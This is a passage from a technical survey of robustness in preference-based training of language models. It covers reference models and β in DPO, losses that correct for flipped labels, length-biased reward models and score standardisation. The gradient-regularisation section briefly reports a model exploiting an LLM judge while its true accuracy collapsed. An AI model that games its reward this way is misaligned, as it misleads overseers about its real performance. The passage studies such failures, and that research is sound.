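A more serious limitation is that the guarantee sets a minimum for the average true reward but doesn't ensure any improvement over the reference model. Suppose that, in the two-response example, the reward model overrates B by 1.5 points and underrates A by 2.05, which the condition allows. The true rewards are then 2.05 for A and 0.5 for B, and the trained policy earns 1.04 on average, which is above the guaranteed 0.82. But the reference model would have earned 1.74, so training made the model worse without violating the guarantee.

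The same gap appears in Gans's example of a rare exploit. At β = 0.1, the bound calculated from the exact errors guarantees that at least 67% of responses are acceptable. Training actually raises the share from the reference model's 74% to 82%, but the bound is too low to show that training helped.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" for a related reason. The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move but does not correct the scores that determine the direction, so the policy still maximises a wrong reward, only within a smaller region. The paper argues for correcting the reward first.

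### Is DPO already distributionally robust?

In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) distinguish pairwise noise, meaning flipped preference labels, from pointwise noise, meaning low-quality text in the training data. They argue that DPO is inherently robust to pointwise noise and that β controls how robust it is.

Their argument uses distributionally robust optimisation, a method for training on data that may not represent the cases a model will face. It minimises the highest loss over all distributions within some distance η of the training data, rather than the average loss on the data itself. Wu and colleagues write the alignment problem in a similar form, as maximising E_π[r] over all policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most η. The solution is the target π_ref exp(r/β), from which DPO follows.

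The resemblance is only partial, because this maximisation finds the best case, the distribution with the highest reward. The worst case within the same KL limit would be a distribution proportional to π_ref exp(−r/β′), for some positive β′, which favours low-scoring responses. With β and β′ both at 1, the best-case formula gives B a probability of 65% in the two-response example, and the worst-case formula gives it 3%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that they maximise reward, and they reply that the criterion varies between applications. But the formulation keeps the scores r fixed throughout, so it does not guard against errors in them.

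A supporting lemma gives the best β for a given KL distance η as √(Var_ref(r)/(2η)). This is the earlier formula for normal scores, KL = (s/β)²/2, solved for β, and it has no term for noise. Noise enters through a separate assumption that a worse reference model requires a larger η.

The experiments support that assumption. In the first training stage, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews mixed with text from the untuned model. They left the preference pairs for DPO unchanged, so the noise damaged only the reference model. When all the first-stage text was of low quality, β = 0.01 worked better than β = 0.1. In a second experiment, they trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on dialogues and replaced some of the preferred responses in the first stage with rejected ones. The best β fell as the proportion of rejected responses rose.

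When the labels on 40% of the film-review pairs were flipped, however, lowering β did not restore performance to the level of clean data. Wu and colleagues therefore developed a separate loss for flipped labels.

### Two sources of error in one target

These results concern different errors from the worst-case theorem, so they don't conflict with its finding that a larger β gives more protection. The target is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β), so a mistake in either factor distorts it. If the reference model gives a response k times too much probability, this changes the target as much as scoring that response β log k points too high. For k = 9, this is 2.2 points at β = 1 but only 0.22 at β = 0.1. Raising β therefore makes the target less sensitive to errors in the scores and more sensitive to faults in the reference model.

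*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that even a user's true utility is a poor reward to train on when the reference model is biased. In its example, the reference model answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the first at 1 and the second at 2. Training on these values with β = 1 raises the neutral response only to 23%, for an average utility of 1.23. Training on scores of 0 and 3 instead raises the neutral response to 69% and the average utility to 1.69.

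The second set of scores triples the gap, in effect dividing β by three, and increases the divergence from 0.07 nats to about 1.0. By the original penalised objective, training on the exaggerated scores is worse than not training (0.69 against 1.10), and the true values are the best possible reward. The argument therefore depends on judging a policy by its average utility alone. That is reasonable if the penalty matters only as a way to prevent reward hacking, as many developers believe.

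Wang and colleagues limit the training reward to between 0 and B. They prove that the best such reward uses a threshold for each prompt, giving B to responses with utility above it and 0 to those below. This threshold equals the resulting policy's average utility. Because B is finite, the KL divergence has a bound proportional to B/β. In tests that steered a model during decoding without retraining it, the method won or tied more than 66% of comparisons on average, as judged by GPT-4.

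The proof treats the learned reward as the user's true utility. If the learned reward is wrong, a threshold limits the damage from extreme errors, because a response that scores far too high gets no more training reward than any other response above the threshold. But a small error near the threshold can change a response's training reward from 0 to B.

### ADPO under controlled noise

Wang tested this protection directly for ADPO, the loss with two temperatures, by adding errors to the scores and comparing training with and without a reference model. The test used artificial problems small enough for the true reward to be known. In each problem, eight numbers describe a context and eight more describe each of four candidates. A fixed neural network computes the candidates' true rewards. The policy is another network, with 8,000 to 260,000 parameters, trained for 80 passes over 10,000 problems.

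Wang tried four kinds of corruption at three levels each:

- normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 to 2.5, in which 5% to 20% of the errors were outliers ten times as large
- Cauchy noise, a heavy-tailed distribution without a finite mean
- flipped preferences, from 5% to 20%
- contexts that differed between training and testing, with accurate rewards

Success is the probability the model assigns to the best of the four candidates, averaged over 1,000 test problems and ten runs. Guessing gives 0.25. The table shows results at the heaviest level of each corruption and the average over all twelve settings. The listwise column shows the better of two versions that train on all four candidates at once.

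| Corruption | Soft labels, no reference | Hard labels, no reference | Soft labels, reference | Hard labels, reference | Best listwise, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal noise with outliers | 0.375 | 0.418 | 0.725 | 0.675 | 0.734 |
| Cauchy noise | 0.513 | 0.508 | 0.722 | 0.714 | 0.735 |
| Flipped preferences | 0.542 | 0.559 | 0.714 | 0.702 | 0.743 |
| Changed contexts | 0.685 | 0.705 | 0.769 | 0.755 | 0.733 |
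| Average of all twelve | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.745 | 0.730 | 0.774 |

The main result is in the first row, where the method with a reference model scored 0.725 and the one without scored 0.375, an improvement of 93%. Methods with a reference model scored higher in every setting, and the gap was widest under the heaviest noise. The gap also grew with network size. Under moderate, normally distributed noise, the version with a reference model improved from 0.516 to 0.718 as the network grew, while the version without one stayed near 0.42, which suggests that the latter was memorising the noise.

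However, Wang calls the two columns without a reference model "standard DPO". Ordinary DPO has a reference model, so it corresponds to the column with hard labels and a reference. That column averages 0.730, compared with 0.745 for ADPO with soft labels and 0.774 for the listwise versions. The experiment is not evidence that ordinary DPO collapses under noise, and ADPO's advantage over it is small.

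Wang also trained the reference model for 30 steps on clean data before the experiment began, an advantage the baseline lacked. In the main results, soft-label ADPO beat the two baselines by 51% and 68% under moderate normal noise. With a random reference, ADPO's advantage in that setting fell to between 8% and 15%. Wang concludes that anchoring helps regardless of the quality of the reference, and some advantage did remain, but most of the gain seems to have come from the clean data.

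Wang's results are also hard to interpret because Wang computed them from the anchored distribution p̃, which ADPO's loss fits to the target q, rather than from the policy's own probabilities. At the optimum, p̃ equals q for any reference model and any τ. With the same soft labels and a perfect fit, the versions with and without a reference should therefore give the same result. The differences in the table must then come from how training proceeds or generalises, and they do not show that the reference model makes the target itself more robust.

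The anchored distribution also differs from what the policy would produce. With τ = 1, the policy's probability for each candidate is proportional to the reference probability times the anchored probability. Suppose the anchored distribution gives the best candidate 0.725 and divides the rest equally among the other three. If the reference model gives the best candidate only 0.10 and the others 0.30 each, the policy chooses the best candidate 47% of the time. If the reference gives it 0.55 and the others 0.15 each, the policy chooses it 91% of the time. Since Wang's reference model was trained on clean data, the measure may well understate how good the policies were, but it does not test whether a policy stays good when the reference is poor.

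The full results do not support Wang's claim that hard labels beat soft labels in seven of the twelve settings, or the recommendation to use hard labels for extreme random noise. With a reference model, soft labels win in nine settings, including all three levels of normal noise. Without one, hard labels win in ten. The measure somewhat favours hard labels, because a perfect fit to a soft label leaves some probability on the other candidates. This makes the nine wins for soft labels more notable, though their average lead is only 0.015.

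### Fixed and moving references

If the protection came from staying close to a trusted model, a fixed reference should do better under noise than one that follows the policy. Wang compared the two using the listwise loss, with one reference frozen after its initial training and the other replaced by a copy of the current policy every five passes over the data.

| Corruption | Fixed reference | Moving reference |
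|---|---|---|
| Normal noise with outliers | 0.702 | 0.780 |
| Cauchy noise | 0.709 | 0.759 |
| Flipped preferences | 0.740 | 0.785 |
| Changed contexts | 0.706 | 0.698 |

The moving reference did better under all three kinds of noise, even though it limits how far the model moves in each stage of training and not its total distance from the original model. A related comparison tested the listwise loss with and without the reference. Including it improved results by 51% under normal noise, 24% under Cauchy noise, 10% with flipped preferences and 3.5% with changed contexts. Together, the two comparisons suggest that taking small steps matters more than staying close to one particular model. Both have the same measurement problem as the main experiment.

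Wang also trained small policies to imitate a larger one in two simulated robot tasks, with labels from the larger policy's value estimates. Policies trained with a fixed reference did better on the first task (279 against 167), and those trained with a moving reference did better on the second (856 against 177). The difference on the first task was within the spread between runs. The fixed reference was also an untrained network, so it could not have protected any good behaviour.

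Evidence from language models also favours moving references. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that resetting the reference gave a higher true reward than lowering β to match. It attributes this to resets leading to flatter regions, where small changes to the policy barely change the score. When two similar responses have close true rewards but very different scores, the reward model must be wrong about that pair. A policy in a flat region produces fewer such pairs, so the reward model is more accurate on that policy's responses.

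The paper then penalises the size of the policy gradient directly, which favours flat regions without any reference model. In its experiments, this worked better than a KL penalty with reward models, rule-based rewards and language-model judges. In one run, a judge that had the correct answers graded a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. The gradient grew sharply just as the model began to exploit the judge and the model's true accuracy collapsed, and the new penalty prevented this. The proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which text does not have. The method also can't detect a reward model that is wrong over a wide, flat region, such as one whose scores rise smoothly with answer length.

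In *APO*, Wang (2025) later turned to language models, training the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 on mathematics problems with the previous policy as the reference. ADPO's loss, three versions of a more general loss and an established reinforcement-learning method all performed comparably. The reward marked answers right or wrong, without added noise, so ADPO's advantage under noisy scores remains untested at this scale.

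### Choosing a reference for a language model

The most detailed study of the reference model in DPO is *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* by Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024). They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, based on Mistral and Llama 2, on 64,000 response pairs that GPT-4 had scored. They added no noise, so their results show what the reference model contributes in ordinary training. They evaluated the models with the length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own.

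With its own starting point as the reference, the Mistral model improved from 7.6 to 14.0 at β = 0.1 and to 16.3 at β = 0.01, but only to 12.4 at β = 0.005. The Llama-based model, Tulu 2, peaked at β = 0.02 and produced degenerate text at 0.005. Because the best setting was close to the point of failure, a developer who lowers β to reduce the influence of a weak reference has little margin for error if the reward model's scores are larger than expected.

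A penalty on whole responses also barely constrains individual tokens. Liu and colleagues found that training with a small β caused very large changes in the probabilities of a few tokens. The token that ends a response lost the most probability, and answers became longer. In the Mistral runs, answers grew even longer when the reference model was removed from the loss. The best version without one scored 12.8 and averaged 745 tokens per answer, compared with 359 for DPO. In these runs, the reference model limited the increase in length but did not prevent it.

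Liu and colleagues then replaced the reference with stronger models. The table gives the best score over all values of β.

| Model in training | Before DPO | Own starting point as reference | Mistral Instruct v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.6 | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.5 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

A stronger reference helped only when it came from the same family as the model in training. Llama 3 was by far the best model of the four, but it was a worse reference for Mistral than Mistral's own starting point. With a mismatched reference, Tulu 2 ended up slightly worse than before training. The best β for the well-matched references was 1, about 50 to 100 times the best value when the models' own starting points were the references. This fits the view that β should reflect how much one trusts the reference relative to the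 scores. Mistral's best result, 20.3, is very close to the 20.6 its stronger reference scored by itself, so Mistral may mainly have learned to resemble that reference.

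## Flipped preference labels and the losses that correct for them

When a reward model labels the training pairs, an error in its scores harms DPO only if it flips a label by reversing the order of the two scores. Most robustness tests imitate this by flipping labels at random and measuring how much worse the trained model gets. How well these tests predict the harm from a faulty reward model depends on which labels that model flips.

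### Which pairs get the wrong label

Random noise in the scores flips fewer labels as the true gap widens. Suppose a data set has equal numbers of pairs with true gaps of 0.25, 1 and 3, and each score has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1:

| True gap | Flip rate | Share of all flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 43% | 63% |
| 1 | 24% | 35% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 2% |

Score noise flips 23% of the labels overall, but nearly two thirds of those flips fall on pairs where the two responses are almost equally good. Flipping 23% of the labels in every row would do more damage. The true gaps of the mislabelled pairs would then add up to 2.4 times their total under score noise.

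The two kinds of flip also change DPO's target margins differently. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that flips at a constant rate ε change DPO's target preference probability from p to (1 − 2ε)p + ε. At ε = 0.2 this probability can't exceed 80%, so the target margin can't exceed log 4 ≈ 1.39, however clear the preference is. Score noise imposes no such limit, because it hardly ever flips pairs with wide score gaps.

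Most of the theory behind robust losses assumes that labels are flipped at a constant rate. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* lists this assumption among its limitations and notes that annotators are more likely to mislabel similar responses than distinct ones.

### How much flips cost

Liang and colleagues cite estimates that 20% to 40% of preference labels are noisy, whether people or language models provide them. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) added controlled amounts of noise to preference data for summarisation and dialogue, and found that 10 more percentage points of noise could lower the win rate by 30 points. This is the most quoted figure for the damage, and it describes how bad the effect can be. Other experiments found smaller drops, but later papers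 often repeat the figure as a general property of DPO. The table gives DPO's win rate after random label flips.

| Model and data | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Reddit summaries | 56.8% | 42.4% | 35.2% |
| Mistral 7B, Reddit summaries | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | 60.3% | 58.3% | 55.5% |
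| Llama 3.2 3B, Anthropic dialogues | 84.5% | 81.8% | 79.6% |

The first three rows come from Liang and colleagues and the last two from the symmetric-loss paper. The opponents and judges differ, so only the drops within a row are comparable. Over the first 20 points of noise, each 10-point increase lowered the win rate by between 1 and 7 points.

More recent tests on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters give results in the same range. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, flipped 20% of the UltraFeedback labels for Mistral 7B. SimPO, which uses no reference model, fell from 32.1 to 25.1 on the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, tested DPO with Llama 3 8B on writing reward functions for a public health programme. Its win rate fell from 55% to 45% with 30% of the labels flipped. These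 models are still small by current standards, and none of the tests shows whether larger ones lose less.

### An unbiased correction

If the flip rate is known, a loss can cancel the effect of flipped labels on average. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) does this for DPO with a loss usually called robust DPO or rDPO. Let L(w, l) be the DPO loss when w is labeled the winner, and L(l, w) the loss when l is. Robust DPO chooses a and b so that a·L(w, l) + b·L(l, w), averaged over random flips, equals the loss on the correct label.

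If w is the true winner, the recorded label is right with probability 1 − ε and wrong with probability ε. A wrong label swaps the two terms, so the average is

[(1 − ε)a + εb] L(w, l) + [εa + (1 − ε)b] L(l, w).

The first bracket has to be 1 and the second 0. Solving these two equations gives a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and b = −ε/(1 − 2ε), so the corrected loss is

((1 − ε) L(w, l) − ε L(l, w)) / (1 − 2ε).

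At ε = 0.2, the corrected loss is (4L(w, l) − L(l, w))/3. If the policy's implicit reward gap Δ is 1 in favour of the true winner, the ordinary loss is 0.313 for the right label and 1.313 for the wrong one. The corrected loss is −0.020 for the right label and 1.647 for the wrong one. With 20% of labels flipped, its average is 0.8 × (−0.020) + 0.2 × 1.647 = 0.313, which is the ordinary loss with clean labels.

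The correction makes training noisier. It multiplies the difference between the margin gradients from right and wrong labels by 1/(1 − 2ε), which at ε = 0.2 increases the gradient's variance by a factor of 2.8.

It also requires an accurate estimate of ε. If the developer assumes a rate ε̂ and the labels favour w with probability q, training converges to σ(Δ) = (q − ε̂)/(1 − 2ε̂). The next table shows the resulting margins when the true flip rate is 20% and the underlying preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

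| True gap | ε̂ = 0 (DPO) | ε̂ = 0.1 | ε̂ = 0.2 | ε̂ = 0.3 | ε̂ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 1 | 1.71 | Infinite |
| 3 | 1.22 | 1.65 | 3 | Infinite | Infinite |

Assuming too low a flip rate leaves the margins partly shrunk, and assuming too high a rate is worse because it makes the margins of clear preferences infinite. A single rate is also wrong for nearly every pair when the flips come from score noise. With the data set from the start of this section and the correct average rate of 23%, rDPO would turn true gaps of 0.25, 1 and 3 into margins of 0.53, 3.9 and infinity. Even a perfect correction only restores the margins that clean labels would produce, and those are infinite if the labels always follow a reward model's ranking.

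Unlike rDPO, label smoothing, as in cDPO, shrinks the margin, which adds to the bias that flips cause. With smoothing of 0.2 and a true flip rate of 20%, a true gap of 1 leads to a margin of 0.34, compared with 0.57 under plain DPO. Smoothing helps when each pair has only one label and the model can memorise it, because the smoothed loss stops increasing the margin at 1.39 in the recorded direction, whether or not that label is correct. At ε = 0.2, rDPO keeps pushing towards the recorded label with a gradient of at least 1/3 even after the model has fitted it, so it drives a memorised error further than DPO would.

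This may be why rDPO's results are mixed. In the symmetric-loss paper, rDPO did no better than DPO even when given the true flip rate, scoring 55.2% against 55.5% on UltraFeedback at 40% flips. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, it helped most where noise hurt DPO most, raising Llama 2's win rate on Reddit summaries from 35.2% to 46.0% at the same noise level. cDPO was often worse than DPO, most clearly with Mistral on UltraFeedback (58.9% against 82.7%).

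### Discounting labels that the policy disputes

Another family of losses works without the flip rate by giving less weight to pairs whose label contradicts what the policy has learned from the rest of the data.

Dr. DPO, from Wu and colleagues, multiplies each pair's DPO gradient by a weight proportional to σ(Δ)^(1/β′), where Δ is the implicit reward gap in favour of the labelled winner and β′ is a new temperature. Suppose a batch has two pairs with log σ(Δ) of −0.1 and −1.0, and the second is lower because its label is flipped. At β′ = 0.1, the example Wu and colleagues give, the weights are about 2 and 0. At their recommended setting of β′ = 1, they are 1.42 and 0.58, a much milder correction. The method optimises the best case, as does their formulation of DPO, although they call it distributionally robust. A worst-case method would put more weight on the pairs that fit badly, which are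 the most likely to be flipped.

Symmetric losses get to nearly the same place from a different argument. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(Δ) + ℓ(−Δ) is a constant K. With flips at rate ε, the average loss on a pair is

(1 − ε) ℓ(Δ) + ε ℓ(−Δ) = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(Δ) + εK.

If ε is below one half, flips therefore shrink the loss and add a constant without moving its minimum. The sigmoid loss σ(−Δ) has this property. It is also closely related to Dr. DPO, which at β′ = 1 minimises −log of the average σ(Δ). Over a full data set, that objective has its minimum in the same place as the average sigmoid loss.

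ROPO adds the sigmoid loss to the DPO loss and gives it α times the DPO loss's weight. Liang and colleagues use α = 14. Partway through training, their full method also discards the 20% of pairs with the highest loss and replaces some of them with pairs that contain new responses from the model.

The table compares how strongly each loss pushes Δ towards the recorded label, with ε = 0.2 for cDPO and rDPO. The overall scale of a column matters little because the learning rate can offset it.

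| Δ in favour of the label | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Sigmoid loss | ROPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

DPO and rDPO give the most weight to the labels that disagree most with the policy. The sigmoid loss gives these labels almost no weight, and ROPO reduces their weight to about a third of its maximum. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so Δ is zero for every pair and each loss treats flipped and correct labels alike. Whether the sigmoid loss and ROPO later reduce the weight of a flipped label depends entirely on what the policy learns from the other pairs.

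A symmetric loss, however, discards the strength of preferences. If 60% of raters prefer one response, the sigmoid loss is lowest at an infinite margin, just as it would be if everyone agreed. The symmetric-loss paper proves that such a loss preserves the ranking of responses but not the gaps between their rewards. Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss partly because it leaves minority preferences some probability.

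All three methods did well against random flips:

- Dr. DPO ranked 58.8% of test pairs correctly at 40% flips, against 55.2% for DPO, with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogues. Its win rate was 61.7% against 49.0%. That is higher than the 56.7% it reached without added flips, so the win rates are probably quite noisy.
- The sigmoid loss won 60.7% on UltraFeedback at 40% flips, against 55.5% for DPO. Its lead was already 3 points without added flips.
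- ROPO won 87.7% with Mistral on UltraFeedback at 40% flips, against 82.7% for DPO. On Reddit summaries with Llama 2 it won 79.2% against 35.2%, but half of that lead was there before anyone flipped a label.

In Liang and colleagues' ablation of ROPO with 40% of labels flipped, the loss helped most, raising the win rate by 3.7 points. Filtering added 1.7 more, and the new responses lowered it slightly. Liang and colleagues nevertheless call filtering the most effective part of ROPO. The loss does make filtering more accurate, though. Of the 20% of pairs with the highest loss, about 60% had flipped labels when ranked by ROPO's loss and 34% when ranked by DPO's.

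### Worst-case preferences and ties

DPO-PRO, from Kim and colleagues, assumes that the prompts and responses are reliable and only the preferences are in doubt. It needs a soft label q, the estimated probability that the first response is better, which can come from repeated votes or from a reward model's score gap. The method trains on the worst probability p that satisfies

(p − q)² ≤ ρ q(1 − q),

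where ρ sets how much error to allow for. The worst p is the one furthest from the policy's current opinion, so it always pulls the margin towards zero. At ρ = 0.1, a soft label of 0.95 leads to a margin of 2.0 instead of 2.9, and one of 0.8 leads to 0.7 instead of 1.4. Any label between about 0.35 and 0.65 leads to a margin of zero, so the method treats the pair as a tie.

This handles close pairs sensibly, where score noise causes most flips. But the allowance shrinks as q approaches 0 or 1, so an overconfident reward model removes the protection. If the scores are three times too large, a true gap of 1 becomes a soft label of 0.95 and is treated as a clear preference. With hard labels, the method is identical to DPO.

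Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback with the small Phi-3-mini model, treating one reward model as the ground truth. On the reward-model measures, DPO-PRO beat the alternatives only at flip rates of 0% and 60%, although they write that it did so at every noise level. At 30%, its best win rate was 27.8%, below DPO's 28.2% and Dr. DPO's 29.1%. The lead at 60% is hard to interpret as robustness, because most preference labels are then wrong and the method that learns least from them does best. On the public health task, DPO-PRO's win rate was 63.9% at 30% noise, against 45.0% for DPO, but only 35.3% without noise, against 55.0% for DPO.

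*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) can also reverse a label. It standardises the policy's implicit reward gap using a running mean and standard deviation, and a softmax uses the result, z, to weight three possible states for each pair: a high z favours "clean", a low z favours "flipped", and a z near zero favours "tied". The loss applies these weights to ordinary DPO, DPO with the label reversed, and a term that pulls the margin towards zero, respectively. Training begins with plain DPO, and the correction applies more strongly where one state clearly dominates.

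Across 57 combinations of data set, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons with DPO trained on the same data, and the next best method won 55.5%. That method is labelled rDPO, but the citation is to a length-regularised version of DPO, not to the correction derived above. With Qwen2.5 7B on the Nectar data set, PLC-DPO matched DPO on the original labels and won 56.5% at 20% flips and 72.3% at 30%. ROPO did about as well at those noise levels, winning 56.5% and 69.3%, but won only 25.9% on the original labels. PLC-DPO's distinctive feature helps with ties. When Cho, Ahn and Yun replaced 30% of the pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores, PLC-DPO won 68.5% against DPO, while a method that only chooses between clean and flipped won 51.6%.

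It detects flipped labels only moderately well. With 20% of labels flipped, the average weight on "flipped" was 0.47 for the altered pairs and 0.20 for the rest. Unaltered pairs therefore lose a fair part of their signal, although some of them were probably mislabelled to begin with, since an independent reward model disagreed with 23% of the original labels.

### When the flips follow a pattern

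All the losses that discount or reverse disputed labels rely on the policy learning the right preferences first. This is reasonable when flips are random, because nothing in the text predicts which labels are wrong. The policy then learns the pattern in the correct majority, and the flipped pairs fit poorly. But if a reward model favours some visible feature, the policy can learn to favour it too. The mislabelled pairs then fit well, and the correct labels that go against the bias look like errors.

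Cho, Kim and Kim tested this by flipping labels according to length, so that shorter responses tended to be labeled as preferred. They trained Pythia on Anthropic's dialogues and measured how many test pairs each method, including their own GAPO, ranked correctly.

| Labels flipped | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, by length | GAPO, random | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
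| None | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% | 65.6% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% | 64.9% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 62.7% | 48.3% | 62.8% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% | 59.8% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered DPO's accuracy by 1 point, while flipping 10% by length lowered it by almost 12. Dr. DPO stayed accurate at 10%, but from 20% onwards it did worse than both DPO and random guessing. We would expect this if its weights had started to favour the biased labels. The accuracies don't fall steadily as the flip rate rises, so small differences between them mean little, but that unevenness is much too small to explain Dr. DPO's drop.

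GAPO (Geometric Anchor Preference Optimization) weights each pair by how fragile its margin is. For each batch, it shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the average margin, then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins drop furthest. This roughly doubles the time per training step. GAPO did best under length-dependent flips up to 30% but only tied with DPO at 40%. It also divides log-probabilities by length, as SimPO does, which may account for some of its resistance to a length bias. With 20% random flips, flipped pairs ended up with only 17% less weight than clean ones. In the Mistral test with 20% random flips, GAPO's length-corrected score fell from 35.7 to 27.8, a slightly larger drop than SimPO's, so its advantage there came from a higher starting score.

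A more direct approach is to model each pair's flip rate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) replaces DPO's probability p with (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), where ε is the pair's own flip rate. A small logistic model predicts ε from the responses' lengths, their probability under the policy, and their implicit rewards. If ε is right, the loss has the same optimum on flipped labels as the ordinary loss on clean ones. It also avoids rDPO's heavy push on disputed labels. At ε = 0.2 and Δ = −4, its push is 0.05, versus 1.32 for rDPO. When the estimated ε exceeds one half, the push reverses.

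Estimating ε from the same labels is difficult. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate converges if the policy already gives the true preference probabilities, but those are what the method is trying to learn. Their features also stay the same when the two responses are swapped, so the model can learn that labels are less reliable when the responses differ greatly in length, but not that the errors favour the longer response.

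*One Goal, Many Challenges* (Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues, 2025) solves this using outside information. It treats the labels as a mixture of the true preference and several biases, and assumes that the developer has a small data set rich in examples of each bias. Its method, CNRPO, first trains the model to show each bias when the prompt contains a special trigger. During the main training, a label that the triggered model would also choose gets less weight, since the bias could explain it, and a label that goes against the bias gets more. Once its policy has absorbed the bias, Dr. DPO instead gives more weight to labels that agree with the bias and less to those that go against it.

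In their tests with Llama 2 7B, CNRPO had the lowest harmfulness score at every noise level, for example 2.94 against DPO's 3.67 with 15% of the data biased towards harmful answers. With 30% of the data biased towards long answers, CNRPO won 48.9% of comparisons with the starting model's targets and averaged 363 tokens, while DPO won 36.2% and averaged 407. rDPO won the most, 57.0%, but also gave the longest answers, averaging 450 tokens. GPT-4 was the judge, and such judges can favour long answers, so it is hard to say how much of rDPO's lead reflects quality.

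Random-flip benchmarks can therefore understate or overstate robustness. They are harsher than random score noise because they flip clear preferences as often as close ones. But they are too lenient as a test of a biased reward model, which may mislabel nearly every pair of a certain kind. The guarantee for symmetric losses holds only if each kind of error has a rate below one half. The symmetric-loss paper gives the example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's. That annotator is wrong whenever GPT-3.5's answer is better, and no reweighting of the labels can recover the true preference.

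### Dropping pairs with small score gaps

A simpler remedy is to train only on pairs with a wide score gap. This works well against random score noise. In the data set with true gaps of 0.25, 1 and 3, keeping only pairs with a recorded gap above 2 in either direction leaves 39% of the data and lowers the flip rate from 23% to 6%. It does not help when labels flip at a constant rate, because flips are then as common among wide gaps as narrow ones. Liang and colleagues report that Gao, Alon and Metzler found filtering by a reward model's confidence ineffective against random symmetric noise.

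Filtering pairs by their scores also inflates the recorded gaps, as does labelling the top-scoring response as the chosen one. In the example, the recorded gap exceeds the true gap in the labelled direction by an average of 0.70 before filtering and 1.15 among the pairs that remain. This has little effect on DPO, but squared regression and soft labels would use the exaggerated gaps in training.

With a biased reward model, filtering can strengthen the bias while appearing to clean the data. Suppose half the pairs have a true gap of 3 and half a gap of 1, the better response is the longer one half the time, and the reward model adds 1.5 points to whichever response is longer. The recorded gaps in favour of the better response are then:

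| True gap | Better response is longer | Better response is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

One in four pairs is mislabeled, and the longer response is preferred in three out of four. A threshold of 2 keeps only the pairs in the middle column. Their labels are all correct, but the longer response is preferred in every pair, so a model can fit them all by learning to write longer responses.

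## Putting scores on a common scale before training

Suitable values for β and for a threshold on the score gap both depend on the scale of the scores, so many training methods rescale the scores first. They either divide the scores by their spread among several responses to the same prompt or replace them with ranks. Both methods make a global scale error harmless, but they also discard the sizes of the gaps, which calibrated scores are meant to measure.

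### Standardising within a group

To standardise the scores of a group of responses, one subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for tasks with checkable answers, does this and uses the results as weights on its updates. Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, uses them to build an explicit target instead. For each prompt, the method (TPO) samples K responses from the current policy, standardises their scores to u₁, …, u_K, and sets

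q_i ∝ p_i exp(u_i/η),

where p_i is the current policy's probability for response i, renormalised over the group, and η is a temperature, normally 1. It then fits the policy to q by cross-entropy, so the gradient disappears once the policy matches the target.

Kaddour illustrates the rescaling with two sets of scores, (1, 0, −1) and (100, 0, −100), which rank three responses in the same order. If the policy starts with equal probabilities for all three, the first set of raw scores gives target probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while the second puts almost all the probability on the best response. Standardising turns both sets into (1.22, 0, −1.22), which gives target probabilities of 0.72, 0.21 and 0.06.

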